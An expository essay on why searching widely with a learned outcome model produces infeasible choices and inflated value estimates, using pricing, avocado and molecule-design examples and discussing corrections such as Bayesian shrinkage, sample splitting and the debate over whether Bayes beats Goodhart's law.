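# Over-optimising a learned outcome model: infeasible choices and inflated expected utility

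## Choosing actions with a learned model of their outcomes

Many organisations choose actions by fitting a statistical model to records of past actions and their results, then searching for the action with the best predicted result. Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2024) give two examples in *Model Ensembling for Constrained Optimization*. An investor predicts the return on each asset and buys the portfolio with the highest predicted return that the budget and risk limits allow. A driver predicts the congestion on each stretch of road and takes the route with the shortest predicted journey time. Researchers have used the same procedure to set shop prices and to place refugees in cities where they are likely to find work.

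This procedure can fail when the search is thorough. A model can be accurate for the kinds of action in the records, but the search covers every action the decision-maker can describe. The action it selects is therefore often unlike any in the records. That action may be impossible to carry out, and its predicted value is usually too high.

### The expected-utility rule

The rule for choosing comes from decision theory. Its central quantity is expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines as a weighted average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, the weight on each outcome being the probability that the act leads to it. Let x stand for the situation, a for an action and y for an outcome. Write p(y | x, a) for the probability of y if the decision-maker takes action a in situation x, and u(y) for the utility of y,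 a number that measures how far the decision-maker prefers y to the alternatives. Then

EU(x, a) = Σ_y p(y | x, a) · u(y)

and the rule is to take the action for which this sum is largest. That action is the argmax of EU over the set of actions searched.

*One-Off Decisions*, part of artint.info's online textbook of artificial intelligence, uses a delivery robot as its example. The robot can take a short way, with a 0.2 probability of an accident on the stairs, or a slower long way, where the probability is 0.01. It can also wear pads, which are heavy but soften a fall. On the short way with pads, the utility is 35 after an accident and 95 without one, so the expected utility is 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 95 = 83. The other three combinations have expected utilities of 80.6, 79.2 and 74.55, so the robot should put on the pads and go the short way. Maximising expected utility is safe here because the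 textbook stipulates the probabilities and there are only four actions, all of them possible. When a decision-maker uses a learned model to search a large set of actions, the probabilities are estimates and some of the actions may be impossible.

Utility usually differs from money, since an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. The difference is slight for a firm that makes many small sales, so the example below measures utility in dollars.

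Decision theorists have long disagreed about how to read p(y | x, a). Evidential decision theorists read it as the ordinary conditional probability of y given that the act occurs, whereas causal decision theorists want the probability that the act would bring about y. The two readings agree when the act is statistically independent of the background conditions that help determine the outcome, but in historical records it often isn't. For example, if a hotel charges most in its busy season, its records show high prices alongside full rooms, and a model fitted to them may predict that a higher price in February will fill the hotel. This error is serious but distinct from the one at issue here, and it would arise even if the hotel compared only two prices.

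### Support, feasibility and value

An outcome model is an estimate of p(y | x, a) learned from data. The simplest way to use one is to substitute it for the true probabilities and take the argmax as before. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) calls this the plug-in approach.

How reliable the estimate is depends on the support of the data, meaning the region of situations and actions that the training data cover. *Optimization with Trained Machine Learning Models Embedded* (2022) explains that a model fitted to a limited number of points has to extrapolate when the input lies far from all of them, and extrapolation can be unreliable. An action outside the support, or in a part of it with very little data, is an out-of-distribution action. Papers have disagreed about whether recommending such an action is a strength. *Optimization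 of Tree Ensembles* (2017) used a model built from many decision trees to set the prices of competing brands in 83 stores. In every store, the recommended prices differed from every past set of prices by at least $3.64, summed over the brands, and the paper counts this novelty in the method's favour. *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization* (Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues, 2022) argues instead that unless the search has to stay near the training data, the model's evaluation of the solution can't be trusted, and the solution may also be impractical. A new price may well be better than any old one, but the model's high score for it is weak evidence that it is.

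An action is feasible if the decision-maker can carry it out and it breaks no binding constraint. Textbook decision theory takes feasibility for granted; artint.info lists among its assumptions that agents know what actions they can carry out. In practice, a search can return an infeasible action because someone left out a constraint, such as a clause in a contract, or because a constraint applies to an outcome that the model has to predict. For example, doctors may want a chemotherapy regimen whose total toxicity stays below a limit. If the model underestimates the toxicity of an unusual regimen, that regimen can pass the check but exceed the limit in the patient.

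An action chosen with a learned model has a claimed value, which is the expected utility the model predicts for it, and a true value, which is the expected utility it has in the world. Globus-Harris and colleagues, who call the claimed value the "self-assessed payoff", point out that the two need not be related unless further conditions hold. The two are easy to confuse in practice. Bastani and colleagues examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that fitted a model, optimised a decision with it and reported an improvement. In 53 of them, the evidence for the improvement was a model's prediction. In 35 of those 53, the prediction came from the same model that had chosen the decision, so the gains they report are claimed values.

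We can measure what goes wrong by disappointment and regret. Disappointment is the claimed value of the chosen action minus its true value. Regret is the true value of the best available action minus the true value of the chosen one. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026), on the use of models to screen designs, uses a narrower regret that compares the choice only with the best candidate in the pool that the search examined. This narrower measure ignores good actions that never entered the pool, so the broader one better shows how much value is lost by restricting the search.

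An action can therefore fail by being infeasible, or by being feasible but overvalued. Zhu and Burer (2024) measure these failures separately in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*. Their "function value error" is the gap between the predicted and true outcomes at the chosen solution, and their "feasibility error" is the amount by which the true outcome violates a limit that the predicted outcome satisfied. The distinction is useful because fixing one failure may not fix the other.

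### A seller who searches too far

Suppose a seller of a single product has tried prices spread evenly from $60 to $100, set without regard to who was buying. The true chance of a sale, which the seller does not know, is 1.5 − 0.01 × price. It falls from 90% at $60 to 50% at $100, and is zero at $150 and above. A sale is worth the price received and a failed sale is worth nothing, so the expected utility of a price is the price multiplied by the chance of a sale. The true optimum is $75, where the chance is 75% and the expected utility is $56.25.

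The seller fits a decision tree, a model that divides its inputs into ranges and predicts a single number for each. This tree stores the average sale rate in each band of ten dollars:

| Price band | Predicted chance of a sale |
|---|---|
| $60 to $70 | 0.85 |
| $70 to $80 | 0.75 |
| $80 to $90 | 0.65 |
| $90 to $100 | 0.55 |

Within the range of past prices, these predictions are never wrong by more than five percentage points. The tree has no data above $100, so it applies its last band and predicts a 55% chance of a sale at any higher price, whether $110 or $500. *Decision Trees*, a manual page for the widely used software library scikit-learn, warns that trees are "not good at extrapolation" because they predict a constant within each range.

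Suppose the seller now searches every price up to $10,000. The predicted chance of a sale is fixed at 0.55, so predicted revenue rises in proportion to the price. The argmax is therefore the highest price searched, $10,000, with a claimed value of 0.55 × 10,000 = $5,500. Nobody buys at that price, so the true value is zero, the disappointment is $5,500 and the regret is $56.25. If the search had run to $1 million, the claimed value would have been $550,000. The claimed value is just 0.55, which comes from the sales records, multiplied by the price at which the seller happened to stop searching.

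Suppose also that a contract with the manufacturer caps the price at $120. The choice of $10,000 is now infeasible as well as worthless. Adding the cap to the search makes it return $120, which the contract allows. The tree's estimate for that price is $66, but the true chance of a sale is only 30%, so the true value is $36. The price is feasible but overvalued by $30, and it is worse than every price tried so far. An infeasible price can also be valued correctly. If the contract had capped prices at $70, a price of $75 would be infeasible, although the tree's estimate for it (0.75 × 75 = $56.25) is exactly right.

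Limits of this kind are the usual safeguard in pricing. *Estimating profitable price bounds for prescriptive price optimization* (Inokuma, Ikeda and Takano, 2025) explains that they are difficult to set because a wide range risks unrealistic prices and a narrow one misses opportunities. The $120 cap was too high to be a safeguard, since its purpose was to satisfy the manufacturer and it was unrelated to where the data ended.

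Another repair is to change where the candidates come from. The seller draws five of the prices already charged, scores only those, and picks the one with the highest score. The candidate sampler is the procedure that proposes actions for scoring, and the pool size N is the number of actions it proposes. Here the record of past prices acts as the candidate sampler, and N is 5.

| Price | Predicted value | True value | Predicted minus true |
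|---|---|---|---|
| $62 | $52.70 | $54.56 | −$1.86 |
| $71 | $53.25 | $56.09 | −$2.84 |
| $79 | $59.25 | $56.09 | +$3.16 |
| $88 | $57.20 | $54.56 | +$2.64 |
| $97 | $53.35 | $51.41 | +$1.94 |

The chosen price is $79, with an estimated value of $59.25 and a true value of $56.09. This is a very good decision, since no other price in the pool has a higher true value and the regret against the true optimum is 16 cents. Sampling has prevented a disastrous choice, but the estimate is still $3.16 too high and exceeds what the seller could earn at any price. The tree underestimates the value of two of the five prices and overestimates three, and the argmax is the price with the largest overestimate. This pattern is behind the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to be worth less than its estimate, even when each estimate is unbiased.

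### The same behaviour in real prices

Zhu and Burer report a case much like the seller's with real data. They fitted a demand model made of many small trees to weekly avocado sales in eight regions of the United States from 2015 to 2022, then searched for the prices that would maximise predicted profit in one off-peak week of 2023. Prices were capped at $2.00, and the search set them at the cap in seven of the eight regions, although the average price in the records was $1.14. The predicted profit was $45.84 million after transport and waste costs, whereas a typical off-peak week had brought in $31.10 million before those costs.

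Restricting the search more tightly to the data lowered the predicted profit. It fell to $39.51 million when each region's price had to lie between the lowest and highest on record there, and to $38.02 million when the eight prices together had to be a weighted average of recorded price combinations. It fell to $32.54 million when the prices and predicted demand together had to be a weighted average of recorded combinations of prices and demand.

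Nobody knows what Americans would have bought at $2.00, so the disappointment in this case can't be measured. The falling figures are also weaker evidence than they look, because tightening a constraint can only lower a maximum or leave it unchanged, whether or not the model is wrong in the region the constraint removes. They do show that some $13.3 million of the claimed profit, well over a quarter, depended on extrapolating to combinations of price and demand outside the range of the records.

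There are four candidate remedies. The first is to estimate how much selection is likely to have inflated the estimates and subtract that amount. The second is to choose among sampled feasible candidates, as the seller did with five past prices, because actions similar to those people have already taken are likely to be possible and the model is likely to be accurate about them. The third is to penalise uncertainty by scoring each action at a low estimate of its value, which is known as pessimism. *GEM* (2026), a method for selecting actions from recorded data, combines pessimism with sampling. The fourth is to accept an action that scores well, even if it does not score highest.

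## How maximisation inflates estimates and selects infeasible actions

Advocates of all four remedies can agree on what goes wrong. Choosing the option with the highest of several noisy estimates favours options that the model overestimates by chance. A wide search also reaches actions outside the support of the training data, where the data don't constrain the model's errors. It reaches actions that nobody can carry out as well, and the model scores these like any others. These mechanisms often act together, but more data and a wider search affect each one differently.

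### Selection among noisy estimates

When a decision-maker chooses the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate is too high on average. This happens even if the estimate for every option is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average zero over many repetitions of the analysis, because an option is more likely to have the highest estimate when its error is positive.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Their simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. This scales with the size of the errors, so if the estimates for three equally good projects have a standard deviation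 of $1 million, the one with the highest estimate will on average look $850,000 better than it is.

The regret in this example is zero because no other option was better. Andrew Gelman's blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the curse makes a naive estimate of the result too optimistic, but the decision itself may be perfectly good.

The effect does not depend on normal errors or on equally good options. Ben-Haim gives a short proof. Let c be the chosen option and b the option that is truly best. Write v for a true value and v̂ for its estimate. Then

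v̂_c − v_c ≥ v̂_c − v_b ≥ v̂_b − v_b

The left-hand inequality holds because b is at least as good as c, and the right-hand one because c has the highest estimate. The last term averages zero because the estimate for b is unbiased and the choice of b doesn't depend on the estimates. The first term is the disappointment, so its average can't be negative. That average is positive whenever the errors have some chance of putting another option ahead of the best one. The same inequalities show that, with unbiased estimates, expected disappointment is at least as large as expected regret.

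Real differences between the options reduce the inflation. Smith and Winkler also considered three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, keeping the errors as before. A mistake in their simulation made the published disappointment figures too low, and Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced them:

| Gap between neighbouring options (Δ) | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
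|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

For a gap of one standard deviation, the original figure was 0.22, less than half the correct one. The difference matters because the winning estimate is too high by more than half a standard deviation even at this gap, which is wide enough for the decision-maker to pick the best option almost three times in four.

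Maximisation inflates estimates only when the errors differ between options. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be $10 too high or $10 too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the higher estimate is $5 too high on average. If the errors are always the same, the two estimates are equal, and the chosen option's estimate is right on average. An outcome model usually makes similar errors about similar actions, so choosing among a hundred nearly identical prices leads to much less inflation than choosing among a hundred unrelated investments.

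Errors of unequal size are more harmful because the argmax then favours the options the decision-maker knows least about, which can worsen the decision as well as the estimate. A reader's comment on the post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One has an accurate label of 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but the commenter added random noise to their labels, roughly the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. The labels came out as 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Taking the box marked 60 yields 15 coins fewer than its label (the disappointment) and 5 fewer than the best box holds (the regret). About 94% of the time, at least one of the nine noisy labels would exceed 50 and lead to the wrong choice.

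### How the inflation grows with the pool

When all N options in the pool are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, the expected inflation is the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives exact values for small pools, and *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives them for large pools. The figure for 1,000 options comes from a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*.

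| Pool size N | Expected inflation, in standard deviations of the error | √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 |
| 1 million | 4.86 | 5.26 |
| 1 billion | 6.09 | 6.44 |

The last column shows the standard approximation, which comes from a rough argument. The chance that a normal error exceeds t standard deviations falls off roughly as exp(−t²/2). The largest of N errors lies near the point where that chance is 1/N, and solving exp(−t²/2) = 1/N gives t = √(2 ln N). The approximation grows at the right rate but is too high at every pool size in the table. DasGupta and colleagues recommend abandoning it unless N is "fantastically large".

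The inflation grows slowly, and going from a thousand options to a billion less than doubles it. If selection among modest, normally distributed errors were the only problem, a decision-maker could search very widely and still get estimates that were wrong by only a few standard deviations. The seller's estimate of $5,500 for a product that could earn at most $56.25 needs another explanation.

The slow growth also depends on the errors being normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. DasGupta and colleagues solve the same problem for the Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are far more common. It has no mean, so they use the median of the largest of N draws, which is close to N/(π ln 2) and therefore grows in proportion to N. For a pool of 1,000, that is about 459 times the distribution's unit of scale. We can infer little about the inflation from the number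 of candidates unless we also know how large the model's worst errors can be.

### Extrapolation outside the support

Those worst errors usually lie outside the support. To fit a model, a typical training procedure adjusts it to minimise the sum of squared errors

Σ_i (f(a_i) − y_i)²

where f(a_i) is the model's prediction for recorded action a_i and y_i is the recorded result. Every term in the sum concerns a recorded action, so a wrong prediction about any other action costs nothing.

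In the seller's problem, for example, one model might use the true demand line until it reaches zero at $150. Another might follow the same line up to $100 and predict a constant 50% chance of a sale at every higher price. The two models have identical errors on the records, which stop at $100, but at $200 the first predicts no revenue and the second predicts $100. The seller could not tell which is right from any number of sales at prices between $60 and $100. The prediction at $200 comes from the form of the model, which the seller may have chosen for convenience.

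By itself, this would make predictions outside the support unreliable in either direction. Maximisation selects the ones that are too high. We can write a model's prediction as the true value plus an error:

f(a) = v(a) + e(a)

The search maximises the sum. Near the data, e(a) is small, so a higher prediction usually means a higher true value. Far from the data, e(a) can vary much more than v(a), and when it does, the search mostly finds large errors, as it did with the seller's decision tree.

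Kumar and Geng (2021), in *Designs from data*, describe the same failure in engineering and biology, where researchers want to design a protein, a material or a robot using records of earlier designs. The obvious method is to fit a model that predicts how well a design performs, then improve a design by gradient ascent, repeatedly making the small change that raises the predicted score fastest. They report that this often fails because it produces designs unlike those in the data, with predicted scores that are far too high. The problem is worse with many design variables, because the data then cover less of the space of possible designs. One of their test problems, a controller for a simulated hopping robot, has more than 5,000 variables.

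They compare this process with the making of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered so that a model gets them wrong. To make one from a photograph, an attacker calculates how each pixel affects the model's score for a false label, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises that score. The designer does the same calculation on a different input. The attacker wants the error, however, and keeps the change small so that people will still see the original picture. The designer wants a good design and gets the error by accident, usually with no limit on how far the design can move. An adversarial attack thus shows how much error a search can find even very close to real data. (Kumar and Geng's own method, conservative objective models, runs the search during training and lowers the scores of the designs it finds.)

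Extrapolation can succeed when the model has the right structure. Kumar and Geng give a two-variable example in which a design's value is −x² − y², which is highest when both variables are zero. An ordinary fitted model leads the search close to that point, although no recorded design is nearly as good. Because the two variables contribute separately, the model can learn the best value of each from records that don't contain the best combination. If all the recorded designs had lain along a thin line parallel to the x-axis, the model could have learned almost nothing about y, and the method could not have found an improvement. How far a model can extrapolate therefore depends on facts about the problem that may not show in its accuracy on the records.

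### Searches that leave the set of possible actions

The seller could have priced the product at $10,000, but in other problems most of the search space corresponds to nothing anyone could do. Molecule design provides unusually good figures on this, because software can immediately check whether a proposed structure breaks the basic rules of chemistry.

Chemists often write a molecule as a line of text in a notation called SMILES. The text is valid only if, among other things, every ring closes and every atom has a permitted number of bonds. Gómez-Bombarelli, Wei and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic Chemical Design Using a Data-Driven Continuous Representation of Molecules*, trained two neural networks on 250,000 commercially available drug-like molecules. An encoder turns each molecule's text into a list of 196 numbers, and a decoder turns the list back into text. Another model predicts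 the molecule's properties from the numbers. A chemist can then start from a known molecule, change its numbers to improve the predicted properties, and decode the result.

But many lists of numbers do not decode into a molecule. When Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues generated strings with their networks, between less than 1% and 70% were valid, depending partly on how densely the training data covered the area. The review *Deep learning for molecular design* (2019) reports that about 75% of decoded strings were valid at points near known molecules, compared with 4% at points chosen at random. A similar system by another group produced valid strings 0.7% of the time. Building the grammar of the notation into the decoder raised that to 7.2%, and adding further chemical rules raised it to 43.5%.

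Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues call the regions that decode to invalid text "dead areas". To shrink them, they added noise to the encoded molecules during training, which pushes the decoder to produce valid text over more of the space. They then picked 5,000 points at random and tried to decode each up to 1,000 times. About 74% of the points yielded a valid molecule. The other 26% must almost never decode to one, because even a 1% chance per attempt would almost guarantee a success within 1,000 attempts.

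The property model still predicts a score for a point in a dead area, because it accepts any list of 196 numbers. It was trained only on real molecules, so it had no examples from which to learn that some lists correspond to no molecule. Even mild restrictions on each number can make almost all of the space invalid. As a hypothetical example, suppose a list is valid only if each of its 196 numbers falls within a permitted 90% of its range. The valid share of the space is then 0.9 to the power of 196, or about one part in a billion.

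Molecules that are valid on paper but unstable or impractical to make cause more trouble than invalid text, which a free program can detect and discard. Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues list several kinds that their system produced, including cyclobutadiene, a notoriously unstable ring of four carbon atoms. No quick test can settle whether a chemist could make a given molecule. *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models* (2020) used a program that searches for a chain of reactions that would produce the molecule. The program found a route for 89.8% of the molecules in one standard collection, but for only 68.3% of those in ChEMBL, a database of compounds with measured biological effects. Chemists have already made most of the compounds in ChEMBL, so many of the failures are probably the program's errors. A feasibility check can therefore be an error-prone estimate too,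 and a filter based on it will reject some good actions and pass some impossible ones.

### A test with separate scoring models

In most of these problems nobody measures the true value of the chosen action, so we can't observe the inflation directly. *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019) looks for it indirectly, by checking whether a molecule that one model scores highly also scores highly on other models that played no part in choosing it.

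*Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) describes the experiment by Renz and colleagues in detail and repeats it. The experiment used three small sets of laboratory results, each recording which molecules act on a particular protein. The sets contained 842, 667 and 842 molecules, of which only 40, 140 and 59 were active. Renz and colleagues split each set into halves and trained three models, each made of many decision trees. A molecule's score was the share of trees that classified it as active.

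- The optimisation model learned from the first half, and the search maximised its score.
- The model control learned from the same half but started from a different random seed.
- The data control learned from the second half.

Renz and colleagues ran three search methods ten times on each set. The optimisation score climbed throughout, while the two control scores levelled off well below it and sometimes fell. Practitioners normally treat models that differ only in random seed or training sample as interchangeable, so Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches were exploiting quirks of one model and its data.

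Langevin and colleagues dispute that the search causes this gap. They set aside a tenth of each data set before training, added close chemical relatives of those molecules to get smoother estimates, and compared the models' scores on this enlarged set. The scores already differed on these molecules, although no search had been involved. Among the molecules with the highest optimisation scores, the optimisation and data-control scores differed by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one set, the molecules that the optimisation model scored between 0.5 and 0.6 had data-control scores below 0.2. After allowing for this disagreement, Langevin and colleagues found that the control scores during the search were no lower than expected.

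They then built two tasks on which the models agreed from the start. For the first, they split pairs of similar molecules between the two halves. For the second, they used more trees and made each tree less sensitive to individual records. On both tasks, the control scores kept up with the optimisation score.

This is a good objection to blaming the search methods, but it doesn't remove the inflation. If we pick the ordinary molecules that a noisy model scores highest and a second model scores them lower, that is the optimizer's curse. Langevin and colleagues have shown that selection among noisy estimates could account for the whole gap without any extrapolation. Their remedy fits that explanation, since a less noisy model should produce less inflation. But they also started their searches from molecules held out of the same data set, whereas the original searches started from a random selection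 of ChEMBL. Starting closer to the training data should reduce extrapolation too, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Neither team tested the new molecules in a laboratory, and control models that learned from similar data can make the same mistakes as the optimisation model.

Even on the two tasks where all the scores agreed, one search method produced molecules that no drug chemist would pursue, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and chains of sulphur bonds. Langevin and colleagues conclude that the disagreement between scores and the poor quality of the molecules are largely separate problems. The review *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design* (2025) also warns that molecules generated to maximise a score may be harder to make than those generated to resemble known molecules.

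### More data and wider searches

More data reduce the inflation from selection because the standard deviation of an average falls with the square root of the number of observations. Suppose the seller compares ten products priced at $75, each with a true 75% chance of a sale, after offering each one to 100 customers. The estimated revenue per customer has a standard deviation of about $3.25, so the product with the best record will look about $5.00 better than it is, on average. Offering each product to 400 customers halves that overestimate to about $2.50. The inflation grows slowly with the number of products. Comparing 1,000 such products instead of ten would roughly double it, and offsetting that increase would take about 4.4 times as many customers per product.

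More data of the same kind does not reduce extrapolation error. A million further sales at prices between $60 and $100 would not change the seller's estimate for $10,000. A few dozen offers at $150 would help far more, since they would extend the support. Accuracy can also fall sharply outside the training data. Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues trained a second pair of networks on 108,000 very small molecules. The pair could reconstruct 99.4% of unfamiliar molecules from the same collection, but only 1.4% of the larger drug-like ones. (Part of the drop may reflect a cap of 34 characters on the text it could handle.) Training on more very small molecules would probably have done little to improve reconstruction of the larger ones.

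How a wider search affects extrapolation depends on where the extra candidates lie. Scoring another thousand prices between $60 and $100 adds almost nothing to the seller's error, while scoring a single much higher price can add thousands of dollars. The strength of the search also matters. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* (2026) describes the faults of a score as "relatively contained" when chemists only use it to rank molecules they already have. The risk grows when the score guides the generation of new molecules, because the search can then reach regions where the score no longer reflects what the chemists want.

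More data helps least with infeasibility. Records of actions that people carried out contain no impossible actions, so training an outcome model on more of them does not directly lower its scores for impossible actions. Maximisation is more likely to select an infeasible action when infeasible candidates tend to score well. If one candidate in ten is infeasible and scores are unrelated to feasibility, the top scorer is infeasible one time in ten, regardless of the pool's size. But constraints often exist because the forbidden actions would otherwise be attractive, as with a limit on the dose of a drug or the price of a product. Suppose scores are normally distributed and infeasible candidates score one standard deviation higher on average. The chance that the top scorer is infeasible is then about 29% in a pool of ten and about 70% in a pool of a thousand.

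## The case for correcting the estimates

On one view, the fault lies in the raw estimates rather than in maximisation, and the remedy is to correct them. The expected-utility rule is sound, but it requires the average value of each action given everything the decision-maker knows, and a raw estimate is not that average.

A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler's explanation of the mistake. An estimate is unbiased if, for a fixed true value, the possible estimates average out to that value. But a decision-maker knows the estimate and not the true value, so they need the average of the true values that could lie behind that estimate. When the estimate is unusually high, this average is lower than the estimate, because chance error probably raised it.

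### Shrinking an estimate towards the prior mean

Suppose the true values of the options follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ. This is the prior, which describes what the decision-maker believes before seeing any estimates. Each estimate V equals the true value μ plus an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of μ given V is proportional to the prior density of μ multiplied by the density of V given μ:

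exp(−(μ − m)² / 2τ²) · exp(−(V − μ)² / 2σ²)

Collecting the terms in μ gives another normal distribution, the posterior, whose mean is

(m/τ² + V/σ²) / (1/τ² + 1/σ²) = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] · (V − m)

The corrected estimate is therefore τ²/(τ² + σ²) times as far from the prior mean as the raw estimate. This fraction is close to one when the options differ a lot and the estimates are precise, and close to zero when the options are similar and the estimates are noisy.

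With 100 options, a prior mean of 0 and τ = σ = 1, each estimate has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the highest estimate averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. The correction halves this to 1.77, which is also the average true value of the chosen option. A decision-maker who believes the raw estimate therefore expects, on average, twice the value they get, and the correction removes this bias. Regret is about 0.7 with or without the correction, because halving every estimate leaves the ranking unchanged.

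Correcting the estimates can change their ranking when some are noisier than others. In the example of the ten boxes of gold coins, one box had an accurate label of 50 and nine had noisy labels, the highest of which was 60. A chooser with no prior for the nine boxes can estimate one from their labels, a method called empirical Bayes. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, describe a version that shrinks each estimate towards the group average. The nine labels have an average of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5. The dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves about 5 for τ², so each estimate keeps only 7% of its label's distance from the average. The estimate for the box marked 60 falls to 49.4, and the accurately labelled box becomes the better choice.

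It wins narrowly. If the estimate of τ² had been 10, the box marked 60 would have stayed ahead, and nine labels are too few to tell whether τ² is 5 or 10. Berman and colleagues warn that the estimate of τ² is noisy when there are few options, and that shrinkage can go too far when one option really is much better than the rest.

If the posterior is correct, using posterior means as estimates makes the expected disappointment zero, however the decision-maker selects. Let D be all the data and v̂_i = E[μ_i | D] the posterior mean of option i. The choice c depends only on D, so for any given data c is a particular option, and E[μ_c | D] = v̂_c. The expected disappointment is therefore zero for every possible set of data, and so zero overall. The proof holds for any number of options and any shape of errors, so it covers even an exhaustive search. Because each v̂_i is the expected value of its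 option given the data, choosing the option with the highest v̂_i maximises expected value.

The same approach extends to learned outcome models. If several models are plausible given the data, with probabilities w₁, w₂ and so on, the decision-maker scores an action by averaging its expected utility across the models, weighted by these probabilities. The decision-maker needs no separate rule for infeasible actions, because a failed attempt is one more possible outcome, with its own probability and utility.

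### Whether the prior is right where the search goes

The weak point is the word "correct". In the earlier example, two demand models fit the seller's records equally well: the true line, and one that predicts a 50% chance of a sale at every price above $100. Suppose the seller finds the second model absurd and gives it a probability of 1%. A price of $10,000 then scores 0.01 × 0.5 × 10,000 = $50, which is less than the $56.25 from charging $75, so the seller correctly charges $75. But if the search includes prices up to $1 million, the highest price scores $5,000 and the seller chooses it. More sales records at prices between $60 and $100 would not change the 1%.

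A defender of the correction can reply that $1 million is the right price if 1% is the right probability, because among a hundred such products, the one with flat demand would earn enough to make up for the other 99. This is true, but nobody estimated the 1% by counting products. A seller who had chosen 0.001% would have charged $75, and no record could show which seller was being reasonable.

Abram Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) makes a more general version of this objection. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Demski is writing about AI systems that are uncertain which utility function their designers want, but the argument also applies to uncertain outcome models. If it is unsafe to maximise a function that is somewhat wrong, there is no clear reason to think it is safe to maximise a weighted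 average of several such functions, because the average is also somewhat wrong. The average may withstand a harder search before it fails, but Demski sees that as a difference of degree.

Demski thinks we can't expect a prior to be correct, because the world is more complicated than any probability distribution that someone inside it could write down. Bayesian guarantees often rest on a weaker assumption, called realizability, that at least one of the hypotheses is true. Demski argues that even this may not be enough. An action can score very well under many false hypotheses and terribly under the true one, and still have the highest average. In the worst case, the true hypothesis needs more than half of the total weight to be sure of any influence on the choice.

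Demski puts more trust in calibration, which means checking estimates against results and correcting any consistent error. Suppose options with estimates above 0.99 have turned out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated decision-maker lowers those estimates and takes an option with an estimate of 0.989 instead. Calibration corrects errors that recur often enough to notice, including much of the optimizer's curse. It offers little protection at extreme values that the decision-maker has rarely or never seen.

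Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal Demski was criticising, accepted in the comments that realizability is necessary, but thought it could be achieved by defining the set of hypotheses so broadly that it must include the right one. Armstrong also objected that the one-half threshold holds only if value rises roughly in proportion to resources. If the true utility function drops steeply whenever something essential is missing, a plan that leaves it out will score badly even when that function has a modest weight. Demski agreed that some further assumption is necessary, but was unsure that this was the right one.

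Another commenter argued that the set need not contain the true hypothesis, as long as, for every plan the true hypothesis would rule out, some hypothesis in the set rules it out too. When the hypotheses conflicted, the system would gather more information before acting. Demski replied that further investigation eventually stops being worthwhile. After that, the system can choose a plan that one hypothesis rates very badly because the others together outweigh it. This is most likely with unfamiliar plans, where the hypotheses' predictions differ most. The seller's case is more extreme, because a model with 1% of the weight overrides one with 99%.

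The *AISC team report* (2023), by participants in the AI Safety Camp research programme, comes to a similar conclusion. An agent with ideal beliefs would do best by maximising, but the best actions usually lie where the designers have little data, so the agent has to rely heavily on its prior.

The replies to Demski describe what a good prior would contain, but not how to check that a particular prior contains it. This matters much less when the options are familiar. A company that has tested thousands of changes to its website can see how much their true effects vary and use that record to set the prior mean and τ. There is no such record for prices a hundred times higher than anyone has charged.

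### Corrections that need no prior

Other corrections use separate data to choose an option and to estimate its value. In sample splitting, a firm might use the purchases of half its customers to pick the best of ten products, then use the other half's purchases to estimate that product's revenue. A product that was lucky in the first half has no tendency to be lucky in the second, so the estimate is unbiased. But each step has only half the data, which makes the choice less reliable and the estimate less precise. Cross-fitting recovers some of the loss by swapping the two halves and averaging the results.

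Analytical debiasing uses all the data for both steps, then subtracts a calculated correction for the inflation. Bastani and colleagues point out that each formula must suit a particular optimisation method, and that these corrections generally assume the model's predictions were unbiased before selection. One variant calculates which estimates the winner could have had, given that it won. According to Berman and colleagues, this variant can produce infinitely long confidence intervals when the leading options are nearly tied.

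Berman and colleagues also compared corrections in simulated experiments and found that no method was best for every purpose. Cross-fitting gave the least biased estimates when the treatments were similar, but the uncorrected estimate did best when they differed greatly. The uncorrected estimate was also best for choosing a treatment, because it uses all the data for that task. A firm that wants both a good decision and an honest forecast may therefore need a separate calculation for each.

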